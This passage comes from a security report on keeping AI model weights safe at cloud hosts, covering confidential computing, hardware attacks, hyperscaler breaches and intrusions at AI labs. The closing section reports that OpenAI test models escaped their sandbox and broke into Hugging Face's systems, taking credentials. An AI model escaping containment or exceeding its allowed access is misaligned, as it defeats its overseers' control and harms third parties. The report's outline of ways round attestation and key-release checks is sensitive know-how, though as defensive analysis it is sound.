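|---|---|---|
| 1. Storage | The lab encrypts the weights and uploads them. | The host can copy the encrypted file and keep it. |
| 2. Start-up | The host starts the loader, and a security chip records the software's fingerprints. | The host must record them honestly and protect the signing key, or a fake loader could pass. |
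| 3. Key request | The loader sends the signed fingerprints and a temporary public key to the key service. | The host carries the traffic and could exploit a weakness in the connection. |
| 4. Key release | The service checks the fingerprints, encrypts the data key with the temporary key and sends it back. | If the host runs the key service, it could unlock the data key for itself. |
| 5. Decryption | The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators. | Whoever controls the hypervisor or can tamper with the hardware may be able to read them. |
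| 6. Request | A front-end server decrypts the user's prompt, converts it to tokens, encrypts it again and passes it on. | This server handles readable prompts but no weights. |
| 7. Answer | The loader decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. | The readable weights remain in the accelerators' memory, so the risk in step 5 lasts as long as the server runs. |

A lab can remove the dependence in step 4 by running the key service elsewhere. The dependence in steps 2 and 5 is harder to remove, because the host owns the hardware and the lab never sees it. Anthropic is also considering a limit on outgoing data at the loader. This would slow a thief who had taken over the loader, but not one who read the memory by tampering with the machine.

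### What the clouds lacked in 2025

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) use a severe threat model in which the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's operating system, network and storage. The lab, the host and the user each treat the other two as possible thieves. If a system met this standard, a lab would have little need to trust the cloud company's employees, because even a dishonest one would find only encrypted data.

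The white paper's aim is more modest than that threat model may suggest. It adopts an industry group's definition, under which confidential computing should make theft by the machine's operator too difficult to be worthwhile. It also covers only inference, so weights can still leak through a careless backup or an exposed training cluster. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the white paper suggests keeping weights unreadable from the start of training, even to the lab that owns them.

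In June 2025, Anthropic compared the three properties of an enclave with what it could rent. Disabled debugging and proof of the running software were widely available, but encrypted memory for AI was not, because the features for sharing such memory with an accelerator weren't well established. Anthropic said it would meanwhile rely on its cloud providers to secure the physical data centre and the hypervisor. Those are the safeguards a lab needs most if it doesn't trust its host. Anthropic also described the project as early research and urged chip designers to add the missing features.

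Amazon has filled part of the gap. In 2024, it set out three goals for protecting AI data (AWSInsider, 2024): keep Amazon's staff out, let customers keep their own staff out, and encrypt the exposed links between devices. Amazon said its Nitro system already met the first two goals and that it planned to extend Nitro's encryption to accelerators.

In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for ordinary virtual servers (AWS 2025). Customers could already set up a server that shut out their own administrators, but they couldn't verify that a running server was set up that way. Now they can, and they can release a key only to servers that pass the check. A summary of a talk at Amazon's annual conference, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, says this brings enclave-like features to servers with GPUs and other AI accelerators. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* notes that the customer still has to configure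 the software image correctly.

For Amazon's accelerators, the published evidence is strongest on attestation. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, also claims that Nitro enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design". This is a claim about Amazon's own system, and a lab that relies on it must still trust Amazon's hypervisor and hardware, as Anthropic did in 2025.

The white paper's analysis excluded the links between accelerators, although they carry data the lab wants to protect. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of accelerators that operates as one system, encrypts every internal data link, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also names AMD's Helios as an alternative based on open standards. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin only in August 2026, so most racks now in use are likely to be older.

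A lab can rent a chip with these features without using them. Some labs sell confidential inference. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that shields prompts and answers from the infrastructure operator, and warns that without confidential computing the operator "can read anything in host memory". Whether Anthropic uses confidential inference is less clear. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) does not include it among ten notable controls on weights, but the list may be incomplete, since Anthropic withheld some details for safety. An online forecast, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70 percent. Its author evidently thought that neither had done so yet.

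### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves, and two recent attacks suggest the limits of the protection enclaves offer. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, summarises both.

TEE.fail, presented in 2025, defeated memory encryption with equipment costing about $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server's memory, which a remote hacker wouldn't have but a host's technician might, whether acting alone, working for a spy or following a superior's orders. An attacker with that access wouldn't need a state's budget.

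TDXRay, a side-channel attack from 2026, reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a virtual machine encrypted with Intel's technology. It did this without breaking the encryption, by observing the pattern of memory use while the software split the prompts into tokens.

Neither result demonstrates the theft of a frontier model. TDXRay recovered text, and recovering terabytes of weights through the same kind of leak would be far harder. However, a thief who already had the encrypted weights would need to steal only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Well-written encryption software is harder to spy on than the code TDXRay targeted, but far less data would have to leak.

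An attacker who steals the key that signs attestations can pass off a fake enclave as a real one, and the key service will then release the data key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this among the risks that a lab inherits from the technology and can't fix by itself. Patches help with some flaws, but they can't easily fix a design that depends on nobody tampering with the hardware.

Confidential computing therefore needs good physical security to work. This somewhat strengthens the case for hyperscalers over a host with a poorly guarded building, where the same chips would be easier to attack. The protection is much weaker against the host itself, because the host decides who can physically reach the servers. A rule requiring two people to be present at a server, one of them answerable to the lab, would address this problem more directly than another layer of encryption.

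### Classified regions

Some of the best-protected commercial clouds serve governments. Amazon runs separate Secret and Top Secret clouds for US agencies, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* shows that versions of its models run there. These versions, called Claude Gov, have extra training for national security work and refuse fewer of the requests it involves. All users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from approved government networks.

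Anthropic's commercial models run in ordinary commercial clouds, which are less tightly secured than the systems that host Claude Gov. As of February 2026, customers could reach Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic's own service. The most capable base for Claude Gov was Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model.

Classified hosting also did little to protect Sonnet 4.5 itself from theft, because Anthropic sold the model commercially as well. The classified clouds mainly protected the government's data and the special training. To get the full benefit for its weights, a lab would have to keep a model out of every less secure place, which means giving up most of its customers.

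Isolation can make a model safer from theft, but the developer may also see less of how it is used. On its commercial services, a lab can watch for misuse and close accounts, but in a classified cloud it may have to leave that to the government. Anthropic said it did not monitor how people used Claude Gov.

### What reviews and proofs can establish

Most of what outsiders know about these protections comes from the companies that sell them. In late 2022, Amazon commissioned NCC Group, a British security firm, to carry out an independent check of Nitro. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the resulting report, examined seven claims, including that no Amazon employee can log in to a host machine, that no administrative command can reach customers' data, and that machines run only tested and signed software.

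The reviewers upheld all seven claims about the AWS Nitro System. The design had no emergency procedure for bypassing the safeguards, and administrators' access expired quickly and covered only a limited number of machines. Liguori's announcement for Amazon, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quoted the reviewers as having "found no gaps" that would compromise the claims.

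In the original, that sentence begins "As a matter of design". Redford and Kuan interviewed Nitro's engineers and read internal documents, but they did no hands-on testing and did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or physical security. They said they could not confirm that Amazon had built the system as its documents described. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as third-party verification of Amazon's limits on operators, but a review of this kind cannot provide that verification.

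Redford and Kuan reported that a malicious insider could do only about as much damage as a small hardware failure, because the design limits how many machines one person can affect. That limit is reassuring for a customer who fears an outage, but much less so for a lab protecting model weights, because a few machines may hold a complete copy.

Amazon has since produced stronger evidence about one component, the part of the hypervisor that separates virtual machines. In June 2026, Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that this component now had a formal proof. The proof covers several properties, including that no virtual machine's private data can reach anyone unauthorised. It applies to every situation that its mathematical model of the program allows, whereas tests check only a selection. The proof is 330,000 lines long by Wilson's count.

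The proof has limits that matter for AI. At launch, Amazon offered the new component only on servers with its Graviton5 processor, so a lab would have to check whether its accelerator servers use it. Saidi says that the verification covers the main steps of starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that Amazon will extend it. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, and so does the software that translates the code into machine instructions. It therefore doesn't rule out an attack by someone who tampers with a server's memory, which would break the assumption about hardware. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a notice to researchers, says that some of the results hold only if the modelling assumptions are accurate.

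Amazon also writes its limits on operators into its service terms, so a customer could claim a breach of contract if an Amazon employee got around them. That gives Amazon a reason to enforce those limits, but a contract claim can't recover stolen weights.

An outside team could try to extract dummy weights from a working accelerator server, first with an administrator's credentials and then with a technician's physical access. None of the reviews and proofs that Amazon cites for Nitro includes such a test. Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the new component's source code and proofs, which would at least let them check the software themselves.

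## The record of breaches at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

State hackers and a dishonest employee have attacked the hyperscalers. Along with reviews and proofs, these attacks give some evidence of how well the companies defend themselves.

Supporters of big-tech hosting sometimes call its security "nation-state-grade", a phrase with no agreed definition. On RAND's scale, it would have to mean at least SL4, the level meant to stop routine state espionage. One successful attack doesn't disprove the claim, because RAND's definition allows for some failures. How hard the attackers had to work and how soon anyone noticed them matter more.

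| Case | Who attacked | What they reached | How long it lasted | Who noticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | A group linked to China | Google's intellectual property and some Gmail accounts | Start date unclear; Google found it in December 2009 | Google | Google rebuilt its login systems |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | A Google engineer | Trade secrets about AI chips and data centres | Nearly a year of copying, discovered 19 months after it began | Google, after a tip | Google cut off his access and called in the FBI |
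| Storm-0558, 2023 | A group linked to China | Email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts | At least six weeks | The US State Department | Microsoft replaced its signing keys and fixed the flaw |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2023–24 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Microsoft's corporate email, source code and internal systems | About seven weeks before discovery | Microsoft | Microsoft widened its security programme |

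### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email at the US State Department, the Commerce Department and other organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account. The Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

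Storm-0558 forged its logins using a copy of a Microsoft signing key. When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The email service then checks the signature instead of asking for a password. With the key, the attackers could create a token in anyone's name.

Microsoft created that key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, so it should have been useless by 2023. But Microsoft was still replacing this type of key by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It also had no alert to warn staff that an active key was getting old.

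The key also belonged to Microsoft's consumer system, so it should not have worked on government accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys in one place, but it had not properly updated the software that told them apart. As a result, Exchange Online, its hosted email service for organisations, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, and the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

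The group targeted selected accounts, including those of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and possibly longer, since Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a premium licence that included logs of every program that opened a mailbox, and its security team had written its own alert for unusual entries. Few if any other victims had the same logs. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later and couldn't fully investigate the earlier activity, because Microsoft had not collected detailed records for customers without the licence. According to the Board, some people whose personal accounts were breached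 took Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them.

A lab that rents from a hyperscaler could face the same problem. If someone uses a forged login to open the lab's checkpoints, the lab can notice only if the host logs the access and shares the log. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs free, including logs of their own access to customers' data, and keep them for at least six months.

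Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. In September 2023, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the meantime, customers had reason to think Microsoft had found and fixed the cause.

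Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network two years earlier. After buying a networking company, Affirmed Networks, Microsoft gave one of that company's engineers a corporate login, but the group had already compromised the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021, it used that access to look for documents about Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and its identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the stolen key but has no direct evidence. A lab that chooses a large host also depends on how carefully the host checks the companies it buys.

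The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, largely because other cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or exposed the attack, and Microsoft had not given enough priority to rebuilding its old identity system. The US government's investigators considered Storm-0558 highly sophisticated, but the group also benefited from a key that Microsoft had failed to retire and a software check that Microsoft had failed to update. Those failures are hard to reconcile with SL4.

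### Midnight Blizzard and the engineers in China

In January 2024, while the Board was still at work, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, had broken into highly sensitive corporate email accounts. In March, Microsoft added that the hackers had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems.

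The attack began in late November 2023 with password guessing. Microsoft said the hackers got into an old test account that had no two-step login, then used its permissions to reach staff email. Its security team detected the attack on 12 January 2024, faster than in the Ding case and, unlike with Storm-0558, without being alerted by an outsider. Criminal gangs can guess passwords too, so the state hackers' skill mattered mainly in what they did after getting in.

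The Board cited the Midnight Blizzard intrusion, which it had not set out to investigate, as evidence that Microsoft had not yet corrected its priorities. That inference is reasonable but a little harsh, because Microsoft had announced its new security programme only weeks before the intrusion began, and a company of its size cannot find every forgotten test account that quickly.

A different weakness came to light in July 2025, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers had no direct access, so they told US-based "digital escorts" with security clearances what to do, and the escorts entered the commands. Many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a harmful command.

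ProPublica did not report a theft through this arrangement, and Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using teams in China for the work. The case is therefore evidence of exposure rather than of a breach. It is relevant to the "two people present" rules in plans for protecting weights, because a second person adds little protection against a skilled insider if that person can't tell what the first is doing.

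### Has Microsoft improved?

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. It covers the weaknesses that Storm-0558 exploited, among many others, and is meant to change how the whole company builds and runs its products. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work done by then at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of labour. The programme was still running in July 2026, when Microsoft published another progress report, *Securing our future* (2026).

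The amount of labour is weak evidence of how much harder Microsoft has become to attack. Microsoft's own summary of progress is more informative. Five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearing completion, 12 had made significant progress, and the other 11 had further to go. Microsoft chose the objectives and assessed its own work, so even completing all 28 would not amount to an independent test.

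There is less independent opinion, and it is older. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out old technology and strengthen its foundations. His view carries some weight because he was a member of the Board that had criticised the company. Thurrott, a journalist responding to an early update in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, accepted that Microsoft seemed sincere but rejected its claim to be making the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Thurrott pointed out that Microsoft had halted development of its core software in 2002 to work on security, and had not done so this time.

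The Board had suggested something close to such a halt, asking Microsoft's leaders to consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until the company had made substantial security improvements. It also wanted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to check every year which identity protections each major cloud company used and to publish the results. A lab would learn more from that annual check than from a company's progress report. The Board did not do a follow-up review of Microsoft before the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

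Later discoveries give a mixed picture. The escort arrangement continued for more than a year and a half after the programme began, until reporters exposed it. In September 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema described a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for organisations, that could have let him act as an administrator for almost any customer. As in the Storm-0558 case, an old service had failed to check properly where a token came from. To its credit, Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report, and it said it had found no sign that anyone had abused it. But two years of work on identity had not removed the flaw before Mollema reported it.

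### Google after Aurora

In 2009, Chinese state hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Google said that it detected the intrusion in mid-December and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and gained access to some Gmail accounts.

The attackers were particularly interested in how Google let people log in. According to the Board, they looked for the source code of account login systems, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies. Google later linked at least one entity associated with Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. If the link is right, much the same opponent attacked Microsoft 14 years later, using a method the industry already knew about.

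Google rebuilt its defences to counter that method. It now records the tokens it issues in a database wherever possible, so it can reject a forged token that has a correct signature but no entry. Google also replaces its signing keys automatically where it can, and some tokens expire sooner than before. Employees log in with physical security keys, and Google no longer trusts a computer merely because it is on the office network.

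Aurora counts both for and against Google. State hackers got in, but Google responded by fixing the weakness they had targeted, while Microsoft left a similar one in place. This doesn't mean Google has kept such groups out ever since, because the public record doesn't show whether attackers failed, went elsewhere or went unnoticed.

### The engineer who copied Google's AI secrets

Defences against forged logins do little to stop an employee who has a genuine login. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), from May 2022 until May 2023 he copied confidential material into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account.

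The stolen material described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from Nvidia-style graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. It did not include model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the trade secrets at more than 2,000 pages.

Google already had many of the safeguards that a lab would want from a host. It had guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors, required two-step logins, and limited the most sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their work. It also used software to monitor certain data transfers and logged uploads to services such as Google Drive. These safeguards did not stop Ding, because his job entitled him to read the documents and passing the material through the notes program helped him avoid immediate detection.

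Google had a chance to uncover the theft in early December 2023, when it noticed Ding uploading another 66 files. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning, and the investigator later testified that the room was very dark. After Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted Google's files, the investigator closed the case.

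Three weeks later, Google received a tip that Ding had been pitching his own AI company to investors in Beijing. Its investigators went through his older activity only after this tip, 19 months after his first upload, and found the main theft. They also found video of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. Google had a system to flag employees whose badge and network connection appeared in different places, which should catch this unless the absent employee stays off the network or hides his location.

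In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The trade-secret convictions stand, but Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government or known that he would.

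On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, but according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay a fine and reimburse Google for losses of more than $189,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500.

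The case doesn't show that China obtained Google's designs. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and that his lawyer told the jury he had never used them or tried to sell them. But Ding did promise in his pitch to investors to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

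A lab choosing a host has reason to worry that such an amateurish theft went undiscovered for 19 months at a company with elaborate monitoring. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling that the evidence showed the theft to be "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders with far more help than Ding seems to have had.

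Weights would be harder to take this way because the files are so large. Google may also guard its models more strictly than its engineering documents. But the company's logs contained evidence of Ding's uploads all along, and no one checked them in time to stop him.

### Amazon's own failures, and its customers'

The best-known theft from Amazon's cloud was mainly a customer's failure. In 2019, a former Amazon employee took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One through a badly configured firewall, which was the bank's responsibility. Critics argued that Amazon should have done more to protect the internal service that gave the thief temporary credentials, and Amazon later introduced a safer version. The case is relevant to judging Amazon's choice of default settings, but the thief did not break into Amazon's own systems.

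In 2022, the security company Orca published a flaw in AWS Glue, Amazon's service for preparing data, that could have given its researchers access to other customers' information. Amazon fixed the flaw and said its logs, which went back to the service's launch, showed no access to anyone's accounts except the researchers' own. With those logs, Amazon could check the whole period in which the flaw might have existed, whereas Microsoft lacked the records to find out how its key had disappeared.

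In July 2025, an outsider inserted an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into a public release of Amazon's AI coding assistant. The outsider exploited a weakness in how Amazon accepted code from a public repository. Amazon said no customer had lost anything. The incident showed that Amazon could approve and distribute malicious code under its own name, although it did not involve the servers that hold customers' data. The protection for weights described earlier depends on nobody being able to get malicious code into the software underneath a lab's virtual machines in this way.

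These incidents are less serious than the intrusions at Microsoft. The Board describes no comparable break-in at Amazon, but it was investigating Microsoft and had no reason to look for one. Amazon's better public record is therefore only weak evidence that state hackers have had less success there.

### Flaws that let one customer reach another

Flaws like those in Glue and Entra matter particularly in a shared cloud, because customers use many of the same services and a mistake in one can give an attacker a path into other customers' data. The attacker doesn't have to trick the victim or find a mistake in the victim's settings. Anyone with a credit card can usually open an account and look for such flaws.

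In November 2024, the security company Palo Alto Networks also described flaws in Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models, that could have let attackers steal fine-tuned model weights. If a customer loaded a malicious model, it could have copied the customer's other fine-tuned models and sent them out. The attack was confined to one customer's project, and Google fixed the flaws.

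Research of this kind shows that dangerous flaws existed, but not that anyone used them. The flaws tend to be in the more elaborate services built on top of a cloud, such as databases and data tools. A lab that rents plain servers and runs its own software avoids many of these services. It can't avoid the identity system, so the Entra flaw is the most serious of the three for a lab on Azure.

Counting published flaws is a poor way to compare the companies. The Board found that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws they can fix without customers having to act. A company that invites researchers in and publishes what they find will therefore seem to have more flaws than one that repairs them quietly. The Board wanted every such flaw listed in the public catalogue the industry already uses for ordinary software.

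### Does it matter that the attackers mostly took email?

In the hyperscalers' defense, these attackers mostly reached email, documents and source code, not the machines that run customers' workloads. After examining its logs and tracking the group, Microsoft was confident that Storm-0558 had affected only Exchange Online. In March 2024, it said it had found no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had entered the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

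The distinction between a company's office systems and its cloud servers also has a technical basis. Amazon's Nitro design, for example, removes the usual way for an administrator to get into a customer's virtual machine, and reading a manager's email doesn't give an attacker that access. The same attacker could therefore break into the office systems without being able to break into the servers, so a breach of one isn't necessarily a breach of both.

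But Storm-0558 stopped at email partly by choice. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to avoid detection. The Board says the stolen key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, and outside companies' applications that relied on Microsoft to identify their users. This doesn't mean the key could have opened a lab's storage on Azure. The flaw Mollema found came closer, because someone who controls a customer's administrator account can usually give themselves access to the customer's servers and storage.

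Identity systems are valuable to a thief because they control who can copy a checkpoint, start a server or change the rules for a decryption key. A forged administrator token could expose encrypted weights just as a hijacked administrator account could, unless the key service releases the key only to approved software and no single administrator can change that rule.

How much the email breaches count against a host therefore depends partly on how the lab has set up its account. They count most if the lab keeps its weights in ordinary cloud storage behind ordinary logins, and much less if it keeps its keys elsewhere and relies on attestation, although the host's staff and hardware remain a risk.

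Stolen documents can also help with a later attack on the machines. Storm-0558 looked for information about Azure's management and identity systems in 2021, two years before it used the stolen key. Ding's files described Google's AI supercomputers in detail, and The Wire China notes that Google rents its AI chips to other companies, including Anthropic. A spy agency with those files would know more about the equipment that runs another lab's models, but it would still have to find a way in, because the files wouldn't contain passwords or keys.

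### How the three compare

The companies differ most clearly in how they handle forged logins. In 2023, Microsoft accepted a token that it had never issued, signed with a key that covered a vast number of customers. Google keeps a database of the tokens it issues, which would have given it a way to spot such a forgery. Amazon gives each customer separate keys, and the customer's software signs each request with a key derived from them. Each signature covers one specific action, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it for a different one.

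These designs limit the damage from one stolen secret, the kind of failure a lab should fear most in a host with millions of customers. But Amazon and Google must still protect the systems that check signatures and tokens, and a thief who controlled one of those systems could still do great harm. The Board also learned about both designs from the companies and did not investigate either company as it investigated Microsoft.

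As of 2023, the evidence on identity security favoured Google and Amazon over Microsoft, which has since done a great deal of work to catch up. The three can't be ranked on insider theft. Google's case is the best documented because a tip exposed Ding and prosecutors took him to trial. Similar thefts at Microsoft or Amazon could have gone unnoticed or ended in a quiet dismissal. A lab can't assume that every hyperscaler offers the same protection, so the *h* in the earlier risk formula should differ between them.

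The record can't supply values for *h*, however, because none of these attackers took a frontier model's weights, and breaking into email is different from stealing weights. A lack of known weight thefts would also be weak evidence that none had happened, because copying leaves the originals in place and the owner may never find out.

A clean record is weak evidence that a host is safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a safe host has a 2 percent chance each year of having a lab's weights stolen, a risky host has a 10 percent chance, and half of all thefts become public. The chance of five years without a publicly known theft is about 95 percent for the safe host and 77 percent for the risky one. Five such years should therefore only slightly raise confidence that a host is the safe kind, even though the risky kind is five times as likely to have the weights stolen in a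 given year.

Few thefts are likely to come to light, which weakens the comparison further. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had bought logs that almost nobody else had. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Google was the only victim of Aurora to confirm its breach and publicly blame China, even though the campaign hit more than two dozen other companies. Microsoft looks worse than its rivals partly because a government panel examined it for months and published the results.

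To help detect thefts that would otherwise go unnoticed, the Board proposed that cloud companies log every access to their most important keys, monitor those logs continuously and keep them for at least two years after a key expires. For a lab, the equivalent would be a record of every machine that has decrypted its weights, stored where neither the host's administrators nor the lab's own can alter the record.

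## How labs fare without a hyperscaler

A hyperscaler's security failures are a reason to avoid it only if the alternative is safer. A lab that rents from a smaller cloud company or runs its own data centre still has to defend its offices, code and staff, and outsiders have got past labs' defences in these areas several times in recent years.

### Break-ins at the labs

| Case | What the intruder reached | Would a hyperscaler's protection have helped? |
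|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Employees' discussions of model design | Very little |
| DeepSeek's open database, January 2025 | Users' chats and secret keys | Perhaps, through safer default settings |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | No, because the way in was a contractor |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Source code | Unclear |
| OpenAI's code, July 2026 | Its main code repository | Very little |
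| OpenAI's conference room, October 2026 | Possibly executives' conversations | No |
| Anthropic's office systems, October 2026 | Sales, personnel and IT records, and staff messages | No |

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details of how the company designed its models. According to Carrier Management (2024), the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. OpenAI ran those systems on Microsoft's cloud at the time, but there is no sign that the hacker tried to get into them, so the case does little to show that Microsoft's security protected them.

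DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, left a database readable by anyone on the internet until the security company Wiz found it. This is the case where a hyperscaler might have helped most, because large clouds close most storage to the public by default and can warn customers about exposed data. A customer can still override the settings.

In 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI through its public user forum. They used Anthropic's Claude to exploit a flaw in third-party software that the forum relied on, and a configuration mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them reach its internal code. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that a fix for the flaw had existed for about a year, and that OpenAI closed the hole within 14 hours of hearing from the researchers. Deutscher dates the break-in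 to June, but NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* dates it to July.

OpenAI told reporters that its main repository contains no model weights and that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. But five people familiar with the company said that anyone who could open the main repository could see the technical details of many projects. Its size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. A thief would therefore have taken mainly research secrets, which a cloud host can do little to protect.

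Cathedral, another startup, got into Anthropic's office systems in October 2026. Its human researchers had tried for several days and failed, but its AI agents succeeded in less than 12 hours by exploiting flaws in business software made by other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic as saying its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic said nobody had accessed source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done, which makes it harder for outsiders to know how far the agents got.

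Contractors can also leak access to a model without exposing its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's disclosures, reports that people working for data-labelling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never accessed the weights.

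Tom's Hardware, apparently describing the same episode, reports that the unauthorised users used information from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Thieves allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data in that breach. A frontier model's weights also take up terabytes, so their size protects them only if someone monitors or limits outgoing data.

In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives met. He has not been convicted. A court filing also alleges that he used a staff AI tool to find out which executives would meet Saudi ministers. The conference-room case involved no hacking of the room, and a more secure data centre would not have kept him out because he worked there.

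Little is publicly known about how Mistral, a French lab, lost its code. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that code on sale in September closely resembled the material that leaked in May, and that Mistral denied a new breach. If the denial is right, code from a single theft was still circulating four months later, and stolen model weights would be at least as hard to recover.

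Published accounts of these seven cases describe stolen messages, code and access, but no stolen weights. Most of the weaknesses were in things a lab would still have no matter who hosted its models, such as login systems, office software and contractors. So the cases are better evidence about the lab's own risk (*a* in the earlier formula) than about the risk at any host.

They also suggest that *a* is fairly high. Hacktron and Cathedral are small companies, and neither needed a state's budget. They might not have been able to take model weights, because labs guard those more closely than staff messages. But a foreign intelligence service could have used the same flaws quietly and stayed longer.

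### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the machines behind Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were models it was testing, which had escaped their sandbox (a closed environment for experiments), according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Over that weekend they obtained credentials for cloud services and moved through several internal clusters. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

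Later findings lowered estimates of the damage. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the customer content the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, apparently connected with the cybersecurity challenges the models were working on. The agents also read some search records. Dubach cautions that a log review that finds no bulk copying does not prove that no data left.

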